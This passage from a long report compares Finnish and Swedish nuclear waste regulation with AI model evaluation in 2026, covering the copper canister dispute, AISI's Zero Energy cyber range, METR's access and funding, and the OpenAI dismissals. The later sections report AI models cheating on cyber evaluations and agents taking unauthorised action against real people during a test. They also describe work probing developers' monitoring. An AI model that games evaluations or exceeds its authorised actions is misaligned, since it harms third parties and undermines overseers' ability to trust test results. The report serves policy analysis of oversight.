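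Even with the licence, Posiva cannot begin operation until STUK has inspected the facility and confirmed in a separate decision that it meets the requirements for doing so, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Posiva repository clears safety review*. Posiva had hoped to be ready by the end of 2026, but it gave no detailed schedule after receiving the licence.

STUK had also proposed conditions that again postponed some work. Posiva had to carry out its first periodic safety assessment earlier than usual, update the long-term safety case and add to some of its disposal plans. The licence gives it ten years for the assessment and the updated safety case. Antti Tynkkynen, STUK's project manager, said that operation would give the first practical experience of the plans and systems, and that Posiva should use it to improve safety (quoted by World Nuclear News).

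This postponement differs from those of 2015 because Posiva can put fuel underground in the meantime. Posiva plans to dispose of at most 60 canisters a year once operation is fully established. Even at that rate from the first day, it would have placed

$$60 \times 10 = 600$$

canisters in ten years, or about 18 per cent of the total. The real number will be lower, because Posiva has not started and will need time to reach full speed. STUK concluded in 2015 that Posiva could retrieve canisters with existing methods, so a serious discovery would not come too late. Acting on it would be far more difficult than correcting a document, however.

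Ten years of operation can show whether Posiva installs the clay and canisters as precisely as planned, but much less about how the clay will behave thousands of years later. The long deadline is therefore easier to justify for questions about installation than for any remaining doubts about the new clay, since Posiva can study the clay in laboratories before it fills many deposition holes.

Sweden is at an earlier stage. SSM still has to approve the preliminary safety analysis report that SKB submitted in January 2025. The government has already granted SKB a licence, so SSM will decide whether SKB has answered the questions left open in 2018.

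## The copper corrosion dispute as a test of the regulators' expertise

The doubts about the canister, over which SSM and the Land and Environment Court disagreed in January 2018, began outside SKB and the regulators. In 1986 Gunnar Hultquist, of the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm, reported that copper corrodes in pure, oxygen-free water and releases hydrogen. Sweden has debated the claim intensively since Hultquist, Szakálos and Wikmark (2007) published new experiments.

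The researchers put copper in oxygen-free water in a cell with a palladium membrane, which lets hydrogen through. A pump on the other side kept removing the hydrogen, and they estimated the corrosion rate from the amount that came through. The cell gave off hydrogen at 20°C and, more slowly, at 8°C. In a second arrangement, they also weighed copper foils and ran a blank test without copper.

### Why the hydrogen pressure matters

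Chemists already accepted that copper can react with water to a tiny extent:

$$2\,\text{Cu} + \text{H}_2\text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cu}_2\text{O} + \text{H}_2$$

The reaction stops when the hydrogen around the copper reaches a certain pressure, in this case about $10^{-9}$ bar. The KTH researchers proposed that copper also forms a compound containing hydrogen:

$$\text{Cu} + \text{H}_2\text{O} \rightarrow \text{CuOH} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{H}_2$$

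This second reaction would continue up to about $10^{-3}$ bar, a million times higher. Both figures come from *Assessment of canister degradation for the encapsulation of spent nuclear fuel* (Strömberg, Calota and colleagues, 2023), an account of the dispute by four SSM staff members.

If water alone corrodes copper, the canister will always be exposed to a corrosive substance, because the clay around it will stay wet permanently. By contrast, the oxygen left at closure is soon gone, and sulphide reaches the canister slowly. At a steady 0.5 micrometres a year, water would corrode through the 5-centimetre copper shell in 100,000 years.

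In reply, SKB told the court that there was no scientific basis for assuming that copper corrodes more in pure water than established science predicts. *Yttrande över Svensk Kärnbränslehanterings AB yttrande* (Szakálos, Rosengren and colleagues, 2017), one of the KTH group's submissions, quotes this statement. SKB also calculated that, even if the critics were right about the chemistry, slow transport would limit the reaction, because hydrogen has to move away through clay and rock before more copper can react.

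The formula given earlier for sulphide shows how strong this limit could be. Each hydrogen molecule that leaves accounts for two copper atoms, so

$$r = \frac{2QhV}{A},$$

where $h$ is the concentration of dissolved hydrogen at which the reaction stops. At $10^{-3}$ bar, a litre of water holds about $8 \times 10^{-7}$ moles of hydrogen. With the same illustrative flow of 100 litres a year and the same exposed area as before,

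$$r = \frac{2 \times 100 \times 8 \times 10^{-7} \times 7.1}{10\,000} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-7}\ \text{cm per year}.$$

The shell would last about 44 million years, compared with 3.5 million in the sulphide example. At $10^{-9}$ bar it would last a million times longer.

The argument that slow transport through the clay protects the copper assumes that hydrogen can leave only in the water. Before the clay is saturated, hydrogen could also escape as gas, and microbes could consume it. SSM thought that the microbes might make some difference. The critics argue that the copper absorbs hydrogen, in which case slow transport would offer less protection.

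### Experiments for and against

In 2009 SSM had outside experts examine the KTH results. In *A review of evidence for corrosion of copper by water* (2009), they recommended an independent experiment, and SSM commissioned one from the Swedish company Studsvik. The equipment consisted of two ultrahigh-vacuum chambers connected by a palladium membrane (Studsvik Nuclear, *Additional measurements regarding corrosion of copper in oxygen free environment*, 2014).

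The work was harder than SSM had expected, and SSM said leaking connectors forced Studsvik to cut back the programme considerably. But copper in oxygen-free water did produce a measurable amount of gas, which a mass spectrometer identified as hydrogen (Becker and Hermansson, 2011, *Evolution of hydrogen by copper in ultrapure water without dissolved oxygen*). SSM concluded that researchers still had to explain how the gas formed and run tests in conditions closer to those of a repository.

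SSM also published the results of a longer experiment by Hultquist's group in *Corrosion of copper in distilled water without molecular oxygen* (2013). The group kept copper in water at 21 to 55°C for up to 19,000 hours (just over two years). Hydrogen reached about 0.4 millibar at 21°C and 1.4 millibar at 55°C, far above the pressure expected from established chemistry. *Corrosion of copper in distilled water without O2*, by Hultquist, Graham and colleagues, reports that X-ray analysis strongly indicated a corrosion product containing both oxygen and hydrogen, and that hydrogen had penetrated well below the corroded surface. However, the group had to expose the copper to air before examining it, and SSM warned that this could have changed the surface.

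SKB paid for a competing experiment with copper of 99.9999 per cent purity, in ultrapure water at 50°C. The researchers worked in a glove box filled with dry nitrogen to keep oxygen out. They also found hydrogen, but according to SKB's report, the pressure at first rose about as much without copper as with it. At least some of the hydrogen must therefore have come from something other than the copper, perhaps the steel container.

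He, Ahn and Gwo (2018) had a similar problem in *Corrosion of Copper as a Nuclear Waste Container Material*. They detected minute amounts of hydrogen but could not attribute it to the copper because their steel pressure vessel was also corroding. They measured copper corrosion of up to micrometres a year in simulated groundwater, depending on how much oxygen remained.

In October 2017 the chemist Boman, who had worked on copper corrosion experiments, complained to the court that Szakálos and colleagues had misquoted results and taken interpretations out of context.

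Field tests are less controlled than laboratory tests but closer to repository conditions. In the LOT experiment at Äspö, SKB buried heated copper in bentonite. The environmental group MKG had long urged SKB to dig up the next package, because one that SKB retrieved in 2006 had shown unexpectedly high corrosion. SKB at first refused, but later retrieved packages that had been in the rock for about 20 years. Strömberg and colleagues report that the copper had corroded about as much as in tests lasting only a few years. If water were steadily corroding the copper, the older packages should have shown clearly more damage. The corrosion products also suggested that oxygen trapped at the start had caused the corrosion. But SKB found fairly convincing signs that sulphide corrosion had begun in part of the experiment.

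More recent work has not settled where the hydrogen comes from. SKB reported in 2025 that the corrosion layer on a copper canister was only about 3 micrometres thick. One of two copper samples contained about 2 parts per million of hydrogen, and the investigators could not explain its source. In another recent SKB experiment, steel sample holders corroded and used up oxygen, and several test cells were accidentally tipped over. The University of Halle's *New publication on corrosion mechanisms of potential container materials* (2026) reports a 2026 study in which the corrosion of copper and iron in bentonite depended on the composition of the water, but the study did not focus on the dispute over pure water.

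There is some evidence for the critics' observation that hydrogen appears, but much less for their explanation. According to Strömberg and colleagues, nobody has isolated and positively identified the proposed compound despite several attempts.

### SSM's experts and their disagreements

SSM consulted people on both sides. In 2012 it commissioned two reviews of SKB's canister evidence, one by Szakálos and his KTH colleague Seetharaman and the other by Scully and Hicks (2012), published as *Initial Review Phase for SKB's Safety Assessment SR-Site*. SSM's requests for information also led SKB to analyse corrosion in more detail. In September 2017 Öberg, an SSM investigator, told the court that the copper was thick enough and that slow transport through the clay and rock would limit corrosion.

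Not everyone at SSM seems to have agreed. MKG's *Translation into English of the Swedish Environmental Court's opinion* claims that SSM's main corrosion expert did not want to approve the application at that stage. MKG campaigned against the application, but there is other evidence of disagreement. Jan Linder, SSM's contact person for the Studsvik experiment, signed a letter from the critics to the government in 2018. MKG describes him as SSM's former corrosion expert.

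SSM's internal working documents also became public. One of the critics, Åkermark (2017), quoted a writer in them as saying that, after 40 years of work, SSM would need very strong arguments to find that SKB could not meet the requirements. This may have been ordinary caution about a major decision, but it comes close to making the regulator prove that the repository is unsafe, although the law puts the burden of proof on the applicant.

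### STUK's long exchange with Posiva

A comparable public dispute came later in Finland, but STUK had already been questioning Posiva about copper for years. *Socio-technical risk governance through dyadic risk dialogue* (Litmanen, Kari and colleagues, University of Jyväskylä, 2014) traces the exchange through official documents from 2003 onwards.

In 2003 Posiva cited contradictory studies of corrosion in oxygen-free, salty conditions and said more research was needed. STUK and its reviewers mostly asked about other risks to the canister, including slow deformation, welding, stress corrosion and microbes. By 2010 STUK had added corrosion in pure, oxygen-free water to the subjects Posiva had to investigate further.

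Posiva's 2012 application left copper's reaction with oxygen-free water out of the canister design. The company considered the evidence weak and expected the reaction to be self-limiting, though it was still studying the question. It predicted less than 1 millimetre of general corrosion in 100,000 years. In 2013 STUK found Posiva's latest research programme insufficient, partly because it lacked new information on stress corrosion and corrosion in oxygen-free water. STUK accepted the programme after Posiva added timetables and references to its licence application.

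According to *Does technical risk dialogue entail socioeconomic valuation?* (Litmanen, Kojo and colleagues, 2017), Posiva announced in 2015 that its investigations had settled the matter and that copper would not corrode significantly without oxygen. In its construction review the same year, STUK asked for more evidence on the copper.

The Jyväskylä researchers thought that years of dialogue had given STUK a partly consultative role and drawn it into helping the project succeed. In their 2017 chapter they made the stronger claim that the institutional setting largely determined the outcome in advance. The documents they used support the first claim better than the second. STUK had rejected a research programme, and it asked for more evidence on copper in the year Posiva declared the question closed. The researchers also had no minutes of STUK's meetings with Posiva, so they could not tell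 how hard STUK pressed the company in private.

STUK could also use the Swedish results, since the two countries planned to use the same kind of canister. Forsström, Becker and colleagues studied whether copper cracks in water containing sulphide, with joint funding from Finland's KYT2022 programme and SSM. But Finnish licensing gave the public little opportunity to take part, and critics had no court hearing like the one in Sweden. STUK may have judged the evidence as well as SSM did, but it never had to defend its judgement against the critics in the same way.

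### Why SSM and the court disagreed

The Land and Environment Court (2018) named five uncertainties about the canister: corrosion in oxygen-free water, pitting caused by sulphide, stress corrosion cracking caused by sulphide, hydrogen embrittlement, and the effect of radiation on pitting, cracking and embrittlement. Stress corrosion cracks form where corrosion and tension act together. Hydrogen embrittlement occurs when metal absorbs hydrogen and becomes brittle.

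The court was also concerned about the "sauna effect". Groundwater entering a hot deposition hole may evaporate and leave its salt behind, making local corrosion worse. SKB expected the vapour to condense in the nearby clay, which would limit the build-up of salt. The critics thought the vapour would escape through cracks into the cooler tunnel and that this could continue for thousands of years.

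SSM and the court used the same risk limit, so they agreed on how safe the repository had to be, but they applied different laws. The court applied the Environmental Code and required SKB to have enough evidence before the government approved the project, giving no credit for research SKB planned to do later. SSM applied the Act on Nuclear Activities, which let it review the safety case again at each later step.

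This explains much of the disagreement over pitting and stress corrosion. In a May 2018 letter to the environment ministry, *Svar på begäran om synpunkter på inlagor rörande kopparkorrosion*, SSM acknowledged that SKB needed to do more work on both and said it expected a detailed quantitative analysis in SKB's next safety report. SSM and the court thus agreed that the evidence was incomplete, but SSM thought the gaps were small enough to leave for a later step.

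On corrosion in oxygen-free water, the court and SSM differed mainly about the science. The court found considerable uncertainty that SKB had not included in its safety analysis. SSM thought the reaction would have little effect whichever side was right, because transport would be slow and the copper was thick. It still wanted SKB to keep the KTH results in its safety reports as a possible alternative model.

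The court and SSM also treated the critics' evidence differently. The court looked for uncertainties anywhere in the case, including the opponents' testimony, and asked whether SKB's calculations covered them. SSM asked how much damage each process could do in the conditions expected at Forsmark. It complained that the critics predicted very early canister failures without traceable data or calculations. This was a fair objection to the predictions, but SKB still had to prove that the canister would last, and the critics could find a gap in SKB's evidence without a complete model of their own.

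The court might have given the same answer even if the law had let it take later research into account. To reach a different answer, it would also have had to accept SSM's view that none of the remaining uncertainties was serious enough to prevent approval.

### SKB's new evidence and SSM's assessment of 2019

On the day of the opinion, SKB's managing director, Eva Halldén, conceded that the company had not fully answered the court's questions about the canister. In 2019, SKB sent the government further evidence on all five questions in *Supplementary information on canister integrity issues* (Hedin, Johansson and colleagues, 2019).

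SSM commissioned four reviews. Two covered corrosion, one modelled canister failures and doses, and one dealt with doses from releases at the surface. For corrosion, SSM again hired Scully and Hicks on one side and Szakálos, now with his KTH colleague Leygraf, on the other.

In *Review of SKB's Supplementary Information on copper canister integrity issues*, Szakálos and Leygraf (2019) found the evidence lacking on every question. The table compares their conclusions with those of SSM's staff, as Strömberg and colleagues later described them.

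| Court's question | Szakálos and Leygraf | SSM's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen-free water | Corrosion inside the metal could penetrate the shell within a few hundred years | The proposed reaction is highly unlikely to matter |
| Pitting | It will occur, and the sauna effect will contribute | It has little effect on whether the repository meets the limit |
| Stress corrosion and embrittlement | Up to 40 per cent of canisters could fail within 100 to 200 years | Stress corrosion is hard to rule out by calculation, but the conditions for it should not last long |
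| Radiation | SKB had done no relevant tests in groundwater | The effect is probably small, but SKB should test the copper it will actually use |

In the first review in *SSM's external experts' reviews of SKB's report on supplementary information* (Scully, Hicks and colleagues, 2019), Scully and Hicks mostly supported SKB on copper corrosion in oxygen-free water. They concluded that nobody had reproduced the high hydrogen pressures from the KTH experiments. They cited an estimate of 1 millimetre of corrosion in a million years and thought that researchers had fully investigated the question.

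Scully and Hicks were less satisfied with the evidence on cracking. In most of the tests, researchers slowly stretched copper samples until they broke. Sulphide reached the copper about 10,000 times faster than SKB expected in a repository with intact clay, which made the tests severe. But the samples broke too soon to reveal a crack that might take decades to start. SKB's results therefore suggested that rapid cracking was unlikely, but provided much less evidence about very slow cracking. Scully and Hicks recommended long tests on samples that already had a crack.

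SSM also calculated what would happen if the critics were right about early canister failures (Strömberg 2019, *Exploratory what-if analysis of some debated canister failure modes*). The most extreme calculation assumes that all 6,000 canisters have failed by the time the repository closes. The most exposed people would then receive about 1 millisievert a year, close to the dose from natural background radiation.

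That dose is reassuring as a limit on the harm, but it would not meet the Swedish requirement. At a risk of about 7 per cent per sievert, it gives

$$0.001 \times 0.07 = 7 \times 10^{-5}\ \text{per year},$$

about 70 times the limit of one in a million. If the dose fell in proportion to the number of failures, the limit would allow only about 85 early failures. A failure rate of 40 per cent would exceed it about 28 times. This scaling is crude, because the dose also depends on which canisters fail and when. But it shows why SSM could not rely on the clay and rock alone and had to decide whether the predictions of early failure were credible.

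SSM decided that they were not, and advised the government on the canister several more times before the end of 2021. The government granted the licence in January 2022. The Land and Environment Court later issued an environmental permit, according to World Nuclear News' *Environmental permit granted for Swedish repository*. The court had probably not changed its mind about copper, since its remaining task after the government allowed the project was to settle the permit and its conditions.

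### Would the regulators have found the problem themselves?

The regulators' own programmes would probably not have led them to ask whether water itself corrodes copper, as the KTH researchers claimed. SITE-94 dealt with corrosive substances in the groundwater, INSITE studied the rock, and the consultants who checked SKB's doses took its canister failure times as given. Such work was poorly suited to challenging an assumption that most specialists shared.

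SKI knew about the claim. *Critical review of the literature on the corrosion of copper by water* (King, 2010), written for SKB, covers tests that SKB published in 1988 and an SKI report from 1995. The regulators therefore didn't need to discover the question, but they needed people who could recognise that an unexpected result deserved another look. SSM had a review of the 2007 results within two years and a new experiment within four.

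Once others had raised the question, SSM could judge the most important part of it by estimating how much copper the proposed reaction would consume in a repository, although it could not establish where all the hydrogen came from. The estimate required expertise in clay and groundwater as well as corrosion, which SSM had built up over decades. The evidence on slow cracking was weaker, and the court's demand gave SSM a reason to examine it again.

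There were few suitable corrosion experts. Scully had reviewed the copper programme of Canada's repository developer with Hänninen, who also advised STUK (*Review of the NWMO Copper Corrosion Program*; Scully, Féron and Hänninen, 2016). This did not disqualify Scully from reviewing SKB's work, but it gave SSM another reason to hire people with no such connection, including SKB's harshest critics.

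Outsiders raised a new question about the canister as late as 2021. In a master's thesis at Aalto University in Finland, Björklund tested the kind of cast iron used for the insert and found that it became considerably harder to deform after being stretched and aged. Others suggested that SKB had not properly allowed for this change, which might reduce the load the insert could bear. SSM concluded that the change would matter only in the very unlikely event that two large earthquakes struck the same canister, but it still wanted the effect investigated further.

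## Staff, money and access of public AI evaluators in 2026

STUK and SSM had a legal duty to judge a complete safety case, and Posiva and SKB could not open a repository without their approval. No public body had quite the same duty for AI in 2026. The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, dealt with a research institute in Britain, a regulator in the European Union, a standards centre in the United States and several private evaluators.

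The idea of a safety case came to AI from older industries. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began researching safety cases for AI systems, both in training and in use. It has since published a template for one part of such a case and an example covering safeguards against misuse.

### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In mid-2026 it reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in May 2024. It also had priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in Hürriyet Daily News.

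If AISI divided 100 technical staff evenly among the seven research areas it lists, each area would have about 14 people, roughly as many as SSM's core review group. But SSM's group spent nearly seven years on one application, whereas AISI, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years.

AISI is a research organisation, not a regulator. It tests models before release because the developers let it, and in 2025 it described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Several of its leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Its chief technology officer once led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Finland's small group of nuclear specialists similarly moved between companies and the regulator.

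Developers are also helping to pay for a related public body, a national AI Biosecurity Lab in the UK. The government is putting in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200 million in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Finland's nuclear companies also pay for research that serves the authorities, but Finnish law sets the amount.

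### Legal powers in the EU and the United States

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers of these bodies. According to the Commission's website, it had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists, policy specialists and technical experts. Under the EU's AI Act, the office can require a developer to hand over documents about a general-purpose model. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

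Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with a turnover of $68 billion, the maximum would be about $2 billion.

The office also draws on outside experts. The Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 members that can alert the office to a model the panel considers dangerous. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, including work on cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Like SSM, the office combines a small core staff with contractors, but it has to cover every large developer that sells in Europe.

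The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. It tests models under voluntary agreements and cannot order a developer to cooperate. In 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly evaluated Kimi K3 and found it less capable in cybersecurity than the leading closed American models.

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

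CAISI has little power of its own but is part of a department that can take a model off the market. Posiva and SKB could read the requirements they had to meet, though Posiva had to work from drafts for a time. In early November the US administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information, so outsiders could not tell what requirements a model had to meet.

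At the state level, California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, provided for an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Neither law requires a developer to get a state agency to approve a safety case before releasing a model.

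### The developers' money and computing

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about $185 million a day, roughly twice the £66 million (about $89 million) that AISI had for a year.

Revenue exaggerates the gap, because most of it pays for work that no safety reviewer would need to examine. But even if only a tenth of Anthropic's revenue went to relevant research and development, that would be $6.8 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, more than 75 times AISI's budget. The comparable ratio for Posiva and STUK was roughly 15 to 1, and AISI has several developers to follow.

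AISI also has access to much less computing than Anthropic. Fortune reports that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The public facilities to which AISI has priority access are worth about $2 billion, and other researchers use them too. The ratio of about 450 to 1 is only a rough guide, because Anthropic's commitments extend over years and largely serve its customers. Computing matters to an evaluator because a model can often do more when it has more computing time to work on a task. In July 2026 AISI warned that cheap tests could understate cyber risks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

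### The UK test on a simulated company network

An evaluator with a fraction of a developer's resources can still answer an important question. In late 2026, AISI wanted to know whether two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, could break into a well-protected company network without human help.

AISI tests this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin,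 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the Centre reviewed the design.

The designers of earlier ranges had planted a weakness for the models to find. They planted none in Zero Energy, so a model that succeeded had to find one the designers did not know about. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. The table shows the results as Constantin reports them.

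| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Multiplying the median costs by the number of successful runs gives about $6,700 for model use. Most of AISI's expense must therefore have been the five months of skilled work on the range.

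Twelve successes in twelve runs make luck an unlikely explanation. If GPT-6.2 Astra really succeeded only 78 per cent of the time, the chance of such a result would be

$$0.78^{12} \approx 0.05.$$

However, this applies only to Zero Energy, since repeating the test on one network cannot show how often the model would succeed on others. No defenders were trying to stop the attack, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Both made the task easier than a real attack on the same network would have been.

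AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI applies this rating to a model that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The test was an independent check of a developer's claim, much like the calculations in which SSM's consultants reproduced SKB's doses.

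The result also means that OpenAI can no longer argue that GPT-6.2 Astra is safe because it lacks dangerous cyber abilities. This is one of the simplest arguments in a safety case, and AISI's template of November 2024 shows how a developer could make it. OpenAI's case now has to rest on safeguards and on its ability to notice and stop people who get around them. Reviewers cannot judge how well those safeguards work from a test done with them switched off.

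AISI had four days in mid-November to test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. It published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. In Finland and Sweden, by contrast, the public could read the nuclear regulator's verdict before the government decided whether to grant a repository licence.

### Tests that the models outgrow

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer. When a model solves a range every time, evaluators can still use the range to measure how fast and cheaply the model works, but not how much more difficult a network it could break into. Harder tests exist. The private evaluator Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 39 per cent of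 the hard ones and none of the hardest group.

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has had the same difficulty with its best-known measure, the time horizon. METR gives models a large set of mostly software tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long those people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

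At that rate, time horizons grow by a factor of

$$2^{5/3.6} \approx 2.6$$

in the five months it took to build Zero Energy. An evaluator therefore has to design a test for models much stronger than those it can try the test on. An evaluator with 30 days' access before release has no time to build such a test from scratch, so it needs to have one ready.

Harder tasks also take people longer to complete, which makes the human comparison expensive. If METR wanted three people to attempt each of 50 tasks that take 27 hours, it would need

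$$3 \times 50 \times 27 = 4050\ \text{hours},$$

or more than two person-years. These numbers are invented, but METR does have trouble keeping up. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that, because of its limited capacity, it may measure some models late or skip them.

As models complete nearly all the tasks in a set, the estimates also depend more on the statistical methods used. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake. The correction lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent but changed those for earlier models less.

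Work that requires judgement is harder still to measure, because no program can check the answers. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can learn from this something about what their models cannot yet do, but experts had to read every design to find it out.

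The models' behaviour also makes evaluation harder. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats may score well without having the ability being tested. In another case, agents in one of AISI's routine cyber tests took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI traced an attempted attack to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, published an account and changed the security of its test systems. An evaluator of dangerous models therefore has to pay for secure facilities as well as researchers.

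### Who pays METR and what it gets to see

METR is funded by donations. It has said it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although companies have given it free model access and computing credits. A developer therefore cannot punish METR for a critical report by cancelling a contract, but it can stop cooperating.

Several developers have given METR much more than a finished model to test. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents will act against the wishes of the companies using them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that each company provided access to its most capable internal models and to the unedited text in which they reason before answering. METR says one of its employees also spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and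 found several new weaknesses.

METR also reviews developers' written arguments. For Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, it received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. SSM's reviewers worked in a similar way on SR-Site, except that Anthropic was free not to answer.

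In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious people or competitors. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can remove certain kinds of sensitive information from them and decides what falls into those categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

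METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see. SSM's reviewers had less of this problem because SKB published most of the reports behind its safety case.

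METR used its freedom to disagree. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the company's conclusion that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of these employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many METR employees.

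The point about authority is hard to answer, because METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent. The point about closeness is weaker evidence of bias, since METR published its disagreement over the threshold and drew attention to the redactions. INSITE, the group that followed SKB's fieldwork, also had six members, no legal powers and years of close contact with the developer. But INSITE advised a regulator that would later judge SKB's application, whereas METR's team can publish its findings but no public authority has to act on them.

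METR's access also makes it a target. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR found no sign that the attackers had obtained anything sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A small evaluator that holds several developers' secrets faces the same attackers as the developers, but has far less money to protect those secrets.

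### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also need AI company employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

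The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

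The two accounts are compatible on some points. A company can ask employees to work with an evaluator and still restrict what they pass on, so Korbak may have been doing his job while OpenAI believed he had broken a rule. But employees who are unsure what they can share may tell an evaluator less than the company would have allowed. SSM avoided some of this uncertainty by sending SKB formal questions and keeping notes of meetings between their staffs.

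### Who reviews the whole safety argument

Most of these bodies examine models, or particular claims about them, and leave the developer's overall argument alone.

| Body | Legal right to demand access | What it mainly examines |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | No | Models and their safeguards |
| EU AI Office | Yes, for general-purpose models sold in the EU | Developers' safety documents, and models when necessary |
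| CAISI | No | Models |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No, but developers must report critical incidents | Incident reports |
| METR | No | Models, and parts of developers' written risk arguments |
| Irregular | No | Models |

METR's reviews examine a developer's reasoning in the most depth, but its November review covered only one section of Anthropic's report. Among the public bodies, the AI Office is the most likely to receive a complete argument. Developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have promised to send the office a report on each of their most capable models, including their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The office can question the report and investigate, but the developer can put the model on sale without waiting for the office's approval.

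## Which of these methods an AI regulator could adopt

An AI regulator could copy most of what STUK and SSM did, but it would need new laws to make developers pay for its reviews, give it access and wait for its decision. The table lists the condition that made each method work in Finland or Sweden and whether that condition holds for AI in late 2026. The last two columns are inferences from the two countries' experience, since no AI regulator has yet tried the methods together.

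| Method | What made it work | Does this hold for AI? | Could a regulator adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees that fund review | The law set the charges, so a company could not shrink a review by paying less | No. Developers' contributions are voluntary | Yes, with legislation |
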